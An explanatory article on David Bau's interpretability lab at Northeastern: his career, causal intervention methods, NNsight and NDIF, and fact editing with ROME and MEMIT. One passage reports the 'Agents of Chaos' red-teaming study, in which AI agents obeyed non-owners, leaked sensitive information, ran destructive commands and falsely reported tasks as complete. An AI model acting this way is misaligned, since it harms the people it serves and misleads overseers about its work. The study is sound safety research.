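# David Bau's interpretability lab at Northeastern University: founding, people and research

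## How David Bau came to start a lab at Northeastern

David Bau is a computer scientist at Northeastern University in Boston, where he has run a research lab in the Khoury College of Computer Sciences since 2022. The lab works on interpretability, examining and changing the internal workings of trained neural networks to study how they compute their outputs. Bau spent about two decades writing software at Microsoft, BEA Systems and Google before he began a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2015. Much of the lab's work grew out of methods from his time at MIT.

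### Why a trained network needs explaining

A programmer chooses each step of an ordinary program, so a puzzled colleague can read the code or ask its author. A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure called an optimizer repeatedly nudges the weights until the outputs fit the examples, and nobody chooses the resulting steps. Bau (2021), in *PhD Defense*, pointed out that this leaves no programmer to ask, so researchers have mostly tested networks from the outside, which can miss flaws in their internal workings. On an earlier version of the lab's site, Bau called it a "luxury" to be able to look at everything that goes on in an artificial network. The numbers inside are hard to interpret, though, because there are so many of them and they have no labels.

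The language models that the lab now studies are mostly transformers, which predict the next word of a text. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a good one predicts "Paris". The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and holds a hidden state for each token at every layer. A hidden state is a list of numbers, often several thousand long. At the start, the hidden state for "Tower" reflects little more than the word itself. Each layer then adds to it. Attention heads copy information from one position in the text to another, which is how information about the tower can reach the last word, "of". MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately. After the final layer, the model converts the hidden state at "of" into a probability for every possible next token.

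Researchers can test where the model holds the information that picks out Paris with a causal intervention, which means changing an internal value while the network runs to see how the output changes. Reading the hidden states gives only a hint, because a pattern that correlates with Paris may play no part in producing the answer. For example, a researcher could run the model on "The Colosseum is in the city of", save the hidden state at "Colosseum" from a middle layer, and paste it over the one at "Tower" in the Eiffel Tower sentence. If the answer switches to Rome, that hidden state carried the information that decides the city. If the answer stays Paris, the information may be somewhere else, or another copy of it may have made up for the loss.

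### From writing software to reading networks

Bau had started a doctorate once before, in computer science at Cornell, after studying mathematics at Harvard. He left with a master's degree soon after his qualifying exams. He also wrote a textbook, *Numerical Linear Algebra*, with his Cornell adviser, Lloyd N. Trefethen, and he used linear algebra again in the MIT work described below. According to his curriculum vitae on the lab's site, he worked at Microsoft from 1993 to 2000, partly on the engine of Internet Explorer, then at Crossgain and its buyer, BEA Systems, until 2003. From 2004 to 2015 he was at Google, where he created the chat service Google Talk and later led teams on Image Search.

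Bau (2017) explained his reasons for leaving Google in *Reinvention*, close to the time he left. He wrote that people are supposed to program computers, but the industry was building computers that program people. His first response was Pencil Code, a website that teaches children to program. Long conversations with Hal Abelson, an MIT professor who also had a desk at Google's Boston office, persuaded him that new tools alone would not change much and that he should work on ideas. So he retired from Google and went across the street to MIT.

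He arrived at MIT expecting to work on making programming easier to learn, but classes in computer security and computer vision made him question that plan. In *Starting at MIT*, written in his first month, Bau (2015) noted that systems built "without detailed intention" were outperforming the ones people had designed on purpose. Two years later he wrote more bluntly, "Humanity is rapidly losing its ability to program its computers." His turn to interpretability can be seen as partly a continuation of his work on Pencil Code, which was meant to help children take control of software. Interpretability might give programmers back some control over software that nobody wrote.

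### What the lab inherited from MIT

Bau's adviser was Antonio Torralba, a computer vision researcher, and Bau's early work examined whether the parts of an image network correspond to anything a person would recognize. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) measured this in convolutional networks, in which each unit scans an image for one pattern and produces a coarse map of where it responds. The team merged several collections of labelled images to get 1,197 visual concepts, from colours and textures to lamps and whole scenes. For each unit, they kept only the strongest 0.5% of its responses, enlarged the map to the size of the image, and compared the marked regions with the labelled regions for every concept. The score was the area that both covered divided by the area that either covered. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score passed 0.04.

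That standard is lenient, so the human check matters. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer of one network, but only 37% in the first. They accepted 91% and 82% of the labels written by people for the same two layers. The method also cannot find a concept that is missing from the labelled images.

Earlier researchers had reported that random mixtures of units were as easy to interpret as the units themselves, in which case a label on any single unit would mean little. *Network Dissection* tested this by replacing the 256 units of a layer with 256 random mixtures that together hold the same information. The replacement is a rotation, which the next layer can undo, so the network's answers need not change. But the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. In a blog post with the same title, Bau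 (2017) took this as a hint that networks may break problems down along lines people can understand, and called it one step in a longer research program.

Many researchers later came to think that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same unit, a hypothesis called superposition, and they trained additional models to separate the concepts. But in late 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its standard evidence from one early image model. Cammarata reports that after ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100% of the units in the last layer are easy to interpret, but presents the essay as a working hypothesis. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also from late 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested single MLP units in language models whose weights anyone can download. The units generally detected harmful text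 better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The 2017 decision to focus on single units looks somewhat better now than it did a few years ago, but whether it was right is still an open question.

A matching region shows only a correlation, because a unit may respond wherever there are trees without helping to draw them. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, therefore moved from networks that classify images to networks that generate them. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, learns to make images by competing with a second network trained to tell its output from real photographs. The team forced chosen units to zero, or to a fixed high value, while the generator ran, and measured how much of an object disappeared or appeared. Objects usually depend on several units, and there are too many sets of 20 out of 512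 to try them all. So the team let the strength of the change to each unit vary from 0 to 1, and used an optimizer to find the strengths that had the largest effect on, say, trees, with a penalty for using many units.

In generated conference rooms, switching off 20 units removed most of the people, and switching off other sets of 20 removed most of the curtains or windows. Tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. The team guessed that the generator had not learned to make conference rooms without chairs. Turning on the same 20 door units added a door to a building, in a size and style that matched the building, but added nothing in the sky or on a tree. Something in the later layers suppressed the signal, and the team could not explain how.

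They also used the method to reduce glitches in generated images. A person needed about ten minutes to identify 20 units associated with visible glitches. Switching those units off cut the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how much generated images differ from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. The team measured both results on images that strongly activated the faulty units, so the improvement applies to the generator's bad images, not its typical ones.

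The random-unit comparison also helps address a broader concern. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that many interpretability methods, including causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations even of randomly initialized networks, which have learned nothing. GAN Dissection seems fairly safe from this problem, since anyone can see the trees disappear and turning off random units did not fix the glitches. The warning is more serious when the effect is a small shift in a probability and the explanation is an interpretation of what some component does.

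### Editing a layer by hand

Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, went from switching units to changing weights. Their aim was to alter a rule, such as what goes on top of a tower, in every image the generator would ever make. To do this they treated one layer as an associative memory, an idea from the 1970s. The layer receives a list of numbers k, the key, which describes the context at one spot in the image. It multiplies the key by its weight matrix W to get a value v, which later layers render as a shape:

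v ≈ Wk

If all the keys were at right angles to one another, W could store every pair without error, and a new pair would disturb none of the old ones. Real keys overlap. The team therefore took the trained weights, W₀, to be the matrix that makes the total squared error over all the stored pairs as small as possible. An edit asks for a new matrix W₁ that still keeps this error as low as it can, but that must return a chosen value v′ for a chosen key k′. For a purely linear layer the answer is exact:

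W₁ = W₀ + Λ(C⁻¹k′)ᵀ, where Λ = (v′ − W₀k′) / (k′ᵀC⁻¹k′)

The matrix C summarizes the keys that the layer normally receives. Λ is the scaled difference between the value the user wants and the value the layer gives now. The vector C⁻¹k′ sets the direction of the change. It gives less weight to whatever k′ has in common with many other keys, so the edit has little effect on other objects. Every row of the change is a multiple of that vector, which makes it a "rank-one" update. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, so the team kept the direction and used an optimizer to search for Λ.

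The user sees none of this. They copy a hat from one generated image, paste it onto a horse's head in another, and mark a few more horse heads to show how broadly the rule should apply. The edit takes about eight seconds on a single graphics processor, and the generator then puts hats on horses.

In a numerical test, the team edited a generator of church images to turn domes into spires or trees, and checked 10,000 images. "Side effects" below is the perceptual distance between the edited and original images outside the domes, so lower is better.

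| Method | Domes to spires | Side effects | Domes to trees | Side effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One layer, constrained direction | 92% of dome pixels | 0.02 | 49% | 0.03 |
| One layer, any direction | 81% | 0.29 | 41% | 0.45 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 41% | 0.36 | 10% | 0.31 |

Without the constraint on direction, the edit changes fewer domes and far more of everything else. The tree edit only half succeeded, and even the spire edit reduced image quality somewhat. Raters judged images from the unedited model more realistic 64% of the time.

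The result was clearer for watermarks, which the generator had learned to reproduce from stock photos in its training data. In 1,000 images, the team counted 64 watermarks in the middle and 26 at the bottom. A rank-one edit removed them all. Switching off 60 units, as in GAN Dissection, left four at the bottom and began to distort the rest of the picture.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, including Bau, extended the approach beyond GANs to image classifiers in *Editing a Classifier by Rewriting Its Prediction Rules* (2021). For example, they used it to make a network treat wooden wheels like ordinary ones. The 2020 paper had already named the language model GPT-3 as the kind of system people would want to rewrite next, and ROME, the method for editing facts that Bau later developed with Kevin Meng, uses the same algebra.

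### A university and not a company

Bau defended his dissertation on August 24, 2021. The next day, in *Assistant Professor at NEU Khoury*, Bau (2021) announced that he would join Northeastern in fall 2022 and invited PhD applicants. He spent the year in between as a postdoctoral fellow in Martin Wattenberg's lab at Harvard. On the page he kept at MIT CSAIL during the move, he set a long-term aim for the new lab of developing a kind of software engineering in which people and trained models teach each other.

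The announcement does not explain why Bau chose a university. His fullest answer came later, in *Freedom and Purpose* (Bau, 2025), which describes what he tells students facing the same choice. He argues that companies and universities are hard to tell apart in good times, when rich companies let researchers publish and explore freely, and rich departments feel like startups. Under competition or a shortage of money, a company will give up researchers' freedom to protect its capability to make valuable products, while a university will give up money to protect the freedom to publish, collaborate and teach. His evidence is the AI industry, where laboratories that used to publish openly have become secretive and steered researchers towards work with direct economic value. Bau doesn't hold this against them, and says he loved working in industry for 20 years.

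An essay from 2025 is weak evidence of what Bau was thinking in 2021, and it generalizes from one person's experience. But it fits his earlier worry about software that nobody understands, since a company may have little reason to explain its models to outsiders.

The case for industry is also strong, and Bau accepts much of it. He grants that companies have the money, hardware and staff. They also have the strongest models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how the interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, investigates misbehaviour in Claude. One worry is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes examining its internals more urgent. No outside lab can run that study unless Anthropic gives it access to those internals.

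The same update bears out some of what Bau predicted. Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term goal of fully understanding how networks work, towards research that should help with safety right away or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Smith, Neel Nanda and six others, describes a turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems chosen for the team's comparative advantage. Both teams give safety, not revenue, as the reason, and neither presents the change as a loss of freedom. Still, if company teams concentrate on what is useful soon, more of the slower research into how networks work falls to universities.

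A university lab's freedom comes with limited access to models. It can examine the internals only of models whose weights the developers release. Large models are also, as Bau writes on the lab's site, "both difficult and expensive to study", so the lab later built NDIF, a shared service for running experiments on them remotely.

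## Recruiting members and getting access to large models

A 2026 version of Bau's CV lists eleven doctoral students and seven postdocs, past and present. In addition to its research, the lab builds and runs NDIF.

### Who has worked in the lab

The table covers twelve people who led or shaped the lab's main projects. Bau gives no start or graduation dates, so the table uses the years of each person's first and latest papers with him. These years are a rough guide, since a paper can appear long after the work and some people kept publishing with Bau after they left.

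| Person | Role | Papers with Bau | Main subject | Next post |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eric Todd | Doctoral student | 2024–2026 | How models pick up a task from examples in the prompt | None listed |
| Nikhil Prakash | Doctoral student | 2023–2026 | How models keep track of objects and characters | None listed |
| Arnab Sen Sharma | Doctoral student | 2023–2026 | Where models hold facts; how they filter lists | None listed |
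| Koyena Pal | Doctoral student | 2023–2026 | What a hidden state reveals about later words | None listed |
| Sheridan Feucht | Doctoral student | 2024–2026 | How models represent and copy whole words | None listed |
| Rohit Gandikota | Doctoral student | 2023–2026 | Erasing and controlling concepts, mostly in image generators | None listed |
| Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman | Master's student | 2023–2026 | Image generators, then the NNsight software | Principal software engineer, NDIF |
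| Kevin Meng | Undergraduate researcher | 2022–2024 | Editing facts in language models | None listed |
| Aaron Mueller | Postdoc | 2024–2026 | Finding the parts of a model behind a behaviour | Professor, Boston University |
| Sam Marks | Postdoc | 2024–2026 | The same, using automatically discovered features | Research scientist, Anthropic |
| Chris Wendler | Postdoc | 2025–2026 | Internals of image generators and protein-folding models | Research scientist, World Labs |
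| Natalie Shapira | Postdoc | 2026 | How models track beliefs; the behaviour of AI agents | None listed |

Two of the three postdocs who moved on to new jobs went to companies. Three people are too few to show a trend, but a lab that trains interpretability researchers has to compete with companies for them.

The other doctoral students are David Atkinson, Alex Loftus, Andy Arditi, Grace Proebsting and Kevin Lu, and the other postdocs are Gabriele Sarti, Benno Krojer and Sheng-Yu Wang. Some recruits already knew Bau. Wang had written papers with him since 2021 as a student at Carnegie Mellon, and Bau sat on Wang's doctoral committee. Bau expected Wang to join in October 2026. Sarti came from a similar project in the Netherlands and, according to Sarti's Khoury College staff profile, joined in 2026 to work on NDIF.

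Several researchers relied on private funding. In *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, for supporting Todd, Prakash, Sen Sharma, Pal, Marks and Bau. Mueller had a fellowship from the Zuckerman programme.

### Working alone and together

One student usually leads a paper, with Bau as the senior author and a few others helping. Gandikota wrote two recent papers with Bau alone. Master's students and undergraduates also do research. Giordano Rogers, whom Bau lists as an undergraduate researcher, is the second author of a 2026 paper with Sen Sharma on how models filter lists.

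Two professors outside the lab often coauthor papers with Bau. Byron Wallace, who works on language processing at Northeastern, is a coauthor of seven papers on Bau's list, and Todd, Pal or Feucht led five of those. Bau has also sat on the doctoral committees of four of Wallace's students. Yonatan Belinkov, of the Technion in Israel, has written eleven papers with Bau since 2022. The two had already organized a course on interpreting deep networks at MIT in 2020, which Bau describes on the lab's home page, *Knowing What Neural Networks Know*. Mueller worked with both Bau and Belinkov as a postdoctoral fellow.

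At the other extreme, Shapira led a 38-author report on AI agents, *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). The agents were language models that could act in a live environment without someone approving each step. They had lasting memory, email accounts and access to the chat service Discord, and they could handle files and run commands on a computer. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with them, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers.

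The team wrote up eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who did not own them, disclosed sensitive information and ran destructive commands. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another. In several cases an agent reported that a task was complete when the state of the computer showed otherwise. The team chose the cases as illustrations, so they show that such failures can happen with realistic tools, but not how often. The project studied agents' behavior, whereas most of the lab's work examines what happens inside a model.

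### Models that universities could not run

Hidden states exist only while a model is running, so a researcher needs some control over the computer that runs it to read or change them. Commercial services such as ChatGPT return only the finished text. Anyone can download an open-weight model and inspect its hidden states, but the larger models need hardware that few university groups have. As Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out, a model with 530 billion weights takes about a terabyte of memory on graphics processors (GPUs). That requires more than a dozen 80-gigabyte GPUs, and the researcher also has to write code that works across all of them.

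To see how much this mattered, the team went through 184 papers on the internals of open-weight transformers and noted the largest model in each. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gets 25%. In 2019–2020, the typical model released to the public was 2.7 times the size of the typical model researchers studied. In 2024, it was 10.3 times the size.

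The cause of the gap is less clear. All 184 papers came from the reference list of one survey, and researchers sometimes choose a small model because it is easier to understand or good enough for the question. But most papers did not use the better open-weight models that were already available, so hardware and engineering probably explain a good part of the gap.

### An NNsight experiment, step by step

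NNsight is the lab's library for reading and changing a model's internal values. It extends PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks. One of the paper's examples is close to the Eiffel Tower experiment described earlier. The user loads Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion weights, and gives it two sentences, "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and "The Louvre is located in the city of". The aim is to copy a hidden state from the first sentence into the second. Slightly simplified, the code is:

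```
with model.trace(sentences, remote=True):
    states = layer.output[0]
    states[1, louvre] = states[0, colosseum]
    answer = model.output.save()
```

Here `layer` is the model's sixth layer. The third line copies the hidden state at the last token of "Colosseum" over the one at the last token of "Louvre". The last line returns the model's output. The same code runs on NDIF's computers if `remote=True` is set and on the user's own computer otherwise.

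In the version the paper describes, NNsight records each operation as Python reads these lines, without yet running or changing the model. It builds an *intervention graph*, whose nodes are values and operations and whose arrows show which operation needs which value. Links called getters carry values out of the model into the user's operations, and links called setters carry the results back. The combined graph of the model and the user's operations must not contain a loop. For example, a user cannot take a value from layer 20 and use it to change layer 5 in the same run, because layer 20 depends on layer 5.

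NNsight then saves the graph as text and sends it to the server, where the model is already in memory. If the model is too big for one processor, each processor holds a slice of its weights and receives the whole graph. When the run reaches the sixth layer, the server gathers the slices of the hidden states, makes the change, splits them again and continues the run. It sends back only what the user asked to save. In this case, the model's answer for the Louvre changes from Paris to Rome.

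Users can also follow the same procedure to compute gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each internal value, or to train a small classifier on the hidden states of a model with 405 billion weights without downloading it.

The graph also lets users share one copy of a model, because an experiment changes the values in one run and leaves the stored weights alone. Anthropic's internal tool Garçon, from 2021, let researchers run any code on the server. That made sharing unsafe, so each user needed a separate copy of the model. Petals, a system that spreads a model over volunteers' computers, avoids this danger by running the experiment on the user's machine, but it has to send hidden states back and forth over the network. In the team's tests, Petals and NDIF ran an unmodified model at about the same speed, but NDIF was much faster when an experiment changed the model's internal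 values.

NNsight has since changed how it runs code. NDIF's *nnsight* explains that version 0.6.2 captures the user's code and runs it directly in a separate thread, which pauses whenever it needs a value the model has not yet produced. This is closer to ordinary programming, but users must now request values in the order the model computes them. The paper's case for safe sharing relied partly on the server receiving a graph of known operations. If the server now runs users' code directly too, it needs some other protection in place of that one.

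### How much time sharing saves

The paper, which the lab presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, compares NDIF with a computer reserved for one researcher. The comparison used activation patching, the kind of copying in the Louvre example, on a batch of 32 sentences.

| Model | Step | Own hardware | NDIF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Loading the model | 6.0 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
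| Llama-3.1-8B | Patching one batch | 0.33 seconds | 1.00 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Loading the model | 43.6 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Patching one batch | 1.99 seconds | 2.37 seconds |

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that remote execution improves running time for models with 3 billion weights or more, but the whole gain comes from not having to load the model. In their measurements, the patching itself was slower on NDIF at every model size. With the 70-billion-weight model, NDIF saves about 43 seconds at the start but takes about 0.4 seconds longer on each batch. Someone with suitable hardware who loads the model once and runs more than about 115 batches would finish sooner without NDIF.

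So speed is a weak reason for anyone who already owns the hardware to use NDIF. The case for NDIF is stronger for people who don't own it, and 2.37 seconds is very good for them.

In the version the team tested, users also had to take turns using the shared model, and with up to 100 simulated users, the typical wait grew roughly in proportion to the number of users. The team planned to combine several users' experiments in a single run but had not yet done so.

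### The grant and its partners

Bau was already giving talks on the need for a national service of this kind in March 2023. In May 2024 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern to build one, called the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). "Inference" here means running a trained model.

Bau leads the project with four Northeastern colleagues: Wallace, Jonathan Bell, Carla Brodley and Arjun Guha. Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence* describes how the partners divide the work. Northeastern writes the software, and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois provides the computers. The Public Interest Technology University Network, a group of 63 universities and colleges, helps bring in researchers from other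 fields.

NDIF was to depend on the DeltaAI cluster, which had not yet fully launched. In NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*, the centre's director, Bill Gropp, looked forward to a full launch later that year. According to Khoury College's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI*, Northeastern would also hold training workshops around the country, and the students who attended would then help colleagues at their own institutions.

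### NDIF in 2026

NDIF is now running and is free for researchers to use. Its models include several sizes of Llama 3.1 and versions of DeepSeek-R1, according to NDIF's *Get Started*. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* adds OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and an image generator, FLUX.1-schnell, and invites users to request other models. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, so the best-known models on the list are much older than the newest open-weight models. People who do not write code can run experiments in Workbench, a web application.

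NDIF lists four staff under Bau and the other lead researchers: Fiotto-Kaufman, the software engineers Michael Ripa and Adam Belfki, and Emma Bortz, who manages outreach. In *Get Involved*, NDIF reports no open jobs but expects to hire students later. The NSF grant still supports the project. NDIF also uses resources from the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that gives researchers access to computing, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*.

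How much people use the service is harder to establish. On its home page, NDIF reports more than 100 universities and labs and more than 1,000 research citations. But a citation doesn't necessarily mean that anyone ran an experiment, and NNsight also works without NDIF. A copy of another NDIF home page on an outside site, *Cracking open AI's black box*, gives a figure closer to actual use. It reports more than 110 published papers that used NNsight or NDIF, but doesn't separate the two.

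### What NDIF cannot reach

NDIF is small for a national service. The same copied page lists one computer with eight H200 processors and six computers with four older A40s each. If that is right, the H200 machine has about 1,100 gigabytes of graphics memory. Llama-3.1-405B in its usual format would take up about 810 gigabytes, so NDIF could keep only one model of that size ready on its best hardware at a time.

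NDIF's *The Fabric* limits the NSF-funded computers to researchers and educators who are based in the United States or have a collaborator there. NNsight is free to download anywhere, but someone abroad without a US collaborator has to find their own hardware.

NNsight also has a faster competitor, *vLLM-Lens*, which is built on vLLM, a program for running language models quickly. Its developers measured it at 10.6 times the speed of the vLLM version of NNsight 0.6.3. They ran the comparison on the cluster for which they had optimized their tool, and they did not test remote execution. They expected a forthcoming version of NNsight to roughly close the gap on a single machine. The result matters mostly to groups with their own hardware, which have the least need for NDIF.

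The biggest limit is that NDIF cannot offer models such as GPT or Claude, because their developers do not release the weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that a company could provide access without releasing the weights by installing the software on its own computers and letting outsiders run experiments there. Bau Lab's *NDIF resilient ecosystem* presents this as a middle way between closed and open models. It argues that closed models concentrate knowledge and power in a few companies, while open ones leave nobody accountable for the damage they do.

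A company would still have good reason to hesitate, because users could work out its model's weights. Many steps in a transformer multiply a list of numbers by a weight matrix, and anyone who can save enough different inputs to such a step, along with their outputs, can solve for the matrix. To keep its weights secret, the company would have to restrict what users may save, and every restriction would rule out some experiments. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues encourage companies to adopt the approach anyway.

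## Locating and editing what a model knows

Bau's work on image generators had shown that changing one layer can rewrite a rule the generator follows, and he next turned to facts in language models. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls a fact, then edited the weights there to change what it recalls. Their running example is the Space Needle, which the model correctly places in Seattle before the edit and places in Paris afterward.

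### Three runs of one sentence

Causal tracing runs the model three times on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, the model answers normally and the researchers save every hidden state. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" before the first layer, so the model has little information about the subject. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%.

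The third run starts with the same noise, but the researchers put back one hidden state from the clean run, for one token at one layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that hidden state carries information the answer depends on. Repeating this for every token and layer maps where the network carries that information.

Meng and colleagues averaged the maps of 1,000 facts. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points, almost half. States in the last layers at the end of the sentence also had a strong effect, as expected, since the answer has to be there by then.

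The peak at the subject's name was a new finding. A GPT model processes text from left to right, so it computes the hidden state at "Needle" before it reaches "is in downtown", and that state can't be an answer to the question. It must hold information about the Space Needle that the model can use later in the sentence.

The team then restored only what the MLP layers or the attention heads had added at that token. Restoring the MLP contribution recovered as much as 6.6 points, while restoring the attention contribution recovered only 1.6. These figures indicate location only approximately, because researchers usually restore the MLP output of several neighbouring layers together.

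To separate the MLP layers' own contribution from information that merely passes through, the team froze these layers at the subject token in their corrupted state and again restored clean hidden states. Restoring states from the lowest layers now had almost no effect, while restoring those from higher layers still did, so the early states needed the MLP layers in between to have their effect. Freezing attention in the same way produced no such change.

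Based on this, Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the network take in a representation of the subject and output facts about it, and that attention in later layers then copies the relevant information to the end of the sentence.

### Moving the Space Needle

The team tested that proposal by editing the model. Each MLP layer has two weight matrices with a nonlinear step between them, and the team treated the second as a store of keys and values, as in Bau's earlier work on image generators. The key represents the subject, and the value represents the information the model retrieves about it. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), has three steps.

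First, the team finds the key k′ for "Space Needle". They run the model on 50 short random texts that each end with the name, record the numbers that enter the second matrix at the last token, and average them. Second, they search for a value v′ that makes the model answer "Paris" when they substitute it for the layer's output. The search also penalizes changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the tower stays a tower. Third, they write the new pair into the weights with the rank-one formula from the image work:

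W₁ = W₀ + Λ(C⁻¹k′)ᵀ

As before, W₀ is the old matrix, C summarizes the keys the layer normally receives, and Λ is the scaled gap between the wanted value and the current one. The team estimated C from Wikipedia text. Finding Λ for the image generators had required an optimizer, but here the team could calculate it exactly.

An edit is useful only if it still works when the prompt is reworded and doesn't change the model's answers about similar subjects. Several methods did about equally well on zsRE, an older test, partly because it checked for damage using unrelated facts. So the team built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to which models initially assign low probability. For each statement, they collected paraphrases and prompts about "neighbours", similar subjects for which the original answer is still correct.

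The table gives results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of these statements. The first two columns show how often the new answer became more probable than the true one. The third shows how often the true answer remained more probable for neighbours. The overall score is the harmonic mean of all three, so one very bad result keeps it low even if the other two are good.

| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Neighbours | Overall |
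| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning with small changes only | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% | 66.9 |
| MEND, a network trained to make edits | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% | 57.9 |
| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% | 35.6 |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% | 89.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model further on the new statement, spread the false answer to neighbouring subjects. Limiting the size of the changes to the model's weights protected those subjects but made the edit fail on about half the paraphrases. ROME avoided both problems.

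The scoring is lenient, though, since the new answer only has to beat the old one. With ROME, the new answer led the old one by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the edited statement and 62.7 on paraphrases, so the edit was weaker when the statement was reworded. Fifteen volunteers also compared longer texts from edited models. They were 1.8 times more likely to call ROME's text consistent with the new fact than text from the restrained version of fine-tuning, but they found ROME's text somewhat less fluent.

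ROME also works in one direction only. "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. An edit therefore changes what the model retrieves when given a particular name, which is hard to describe as a change in belief.

### From one fact to thousands

Meng and colleagues meant ROME as a research tool that edits one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma, Andonian, Belinkov and Bau made a version for many facts, MEMIT, in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2023). ROME forces one new pair into the layer exactly. With thousands of pairs that would be too disruptive, so MEMIT looks for the matrix that fits the old and new pairs together with the smallest total squared error:

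W₁ = W₀ + RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

K now holds all the new keys side by side, and R holds the gap between the wanted and current value for each of them. The team also spread the edit over several layers, so no single layer has to change much. For a single fact, this is MEMIT's only difference from ROME. MEMIT can edit up to 10,000 facts, according to *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023).

### Does tracing show where to edit?

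Meng and colleagues used their tracing results to choose which layers to edit. They found that edits carried over to paraphrases best in roughly the same middle layers where tracing effects peaked. They took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts, although both results were averages over many facts.

Hase and colleagues checked, one by one, 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completes correctly. ROME and MEMIT edit GPT-J somewhere in layers 4 to 9, but for many facts the tracing effect was strongest elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If tracing shows where to edit, edits at layer 6 should work best for facts with a strong tracing effect at layer 6. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success at that layer was −0.13, slightly opposite to this prediction, and in most other layers it was close to zero.

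ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was little variation in its success for causal tracing to explain. They also tested MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, scored paraphrases and neighbours, and changed the task. In one version they erased a fact, and in another they used the same noisy input as causal tracing. Across these tests, once they controlled for which layer had been edited, the tracing result explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in success, which is hard to attribute to a ceiling effect.

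"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (2023) explains its findings by suggesting that information builds up gradually over the layers, so a strong edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. The findings partly fit a 2022 conjecture by Meng and colleagues that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at layer 6 doesn't show that the fact was there before. But edits also worked well outside the middle layers, which the conjecture doesn't cover.

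Hase and colleagues credit causal tracing with revealing the role of MLP layers at the last token of the subject, which is also where ROME works best on average. Tracing therefore still seems informative about the token and the type of layer, but it failed as a guide to which layer to edit for a particular fact. Hase's team and the ROME team both tested models that are small by current standards, on short English sentences.

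### How many neurons a fact needs

A layer may still be too large a unit. Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined individual MLP neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

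The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) that, for 15 of 18 facts, the researchers had to remove between 44 and 273 neurons. When they did this for the fact of who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model replaced García Márquez with Borges, another famous Latin American writer.

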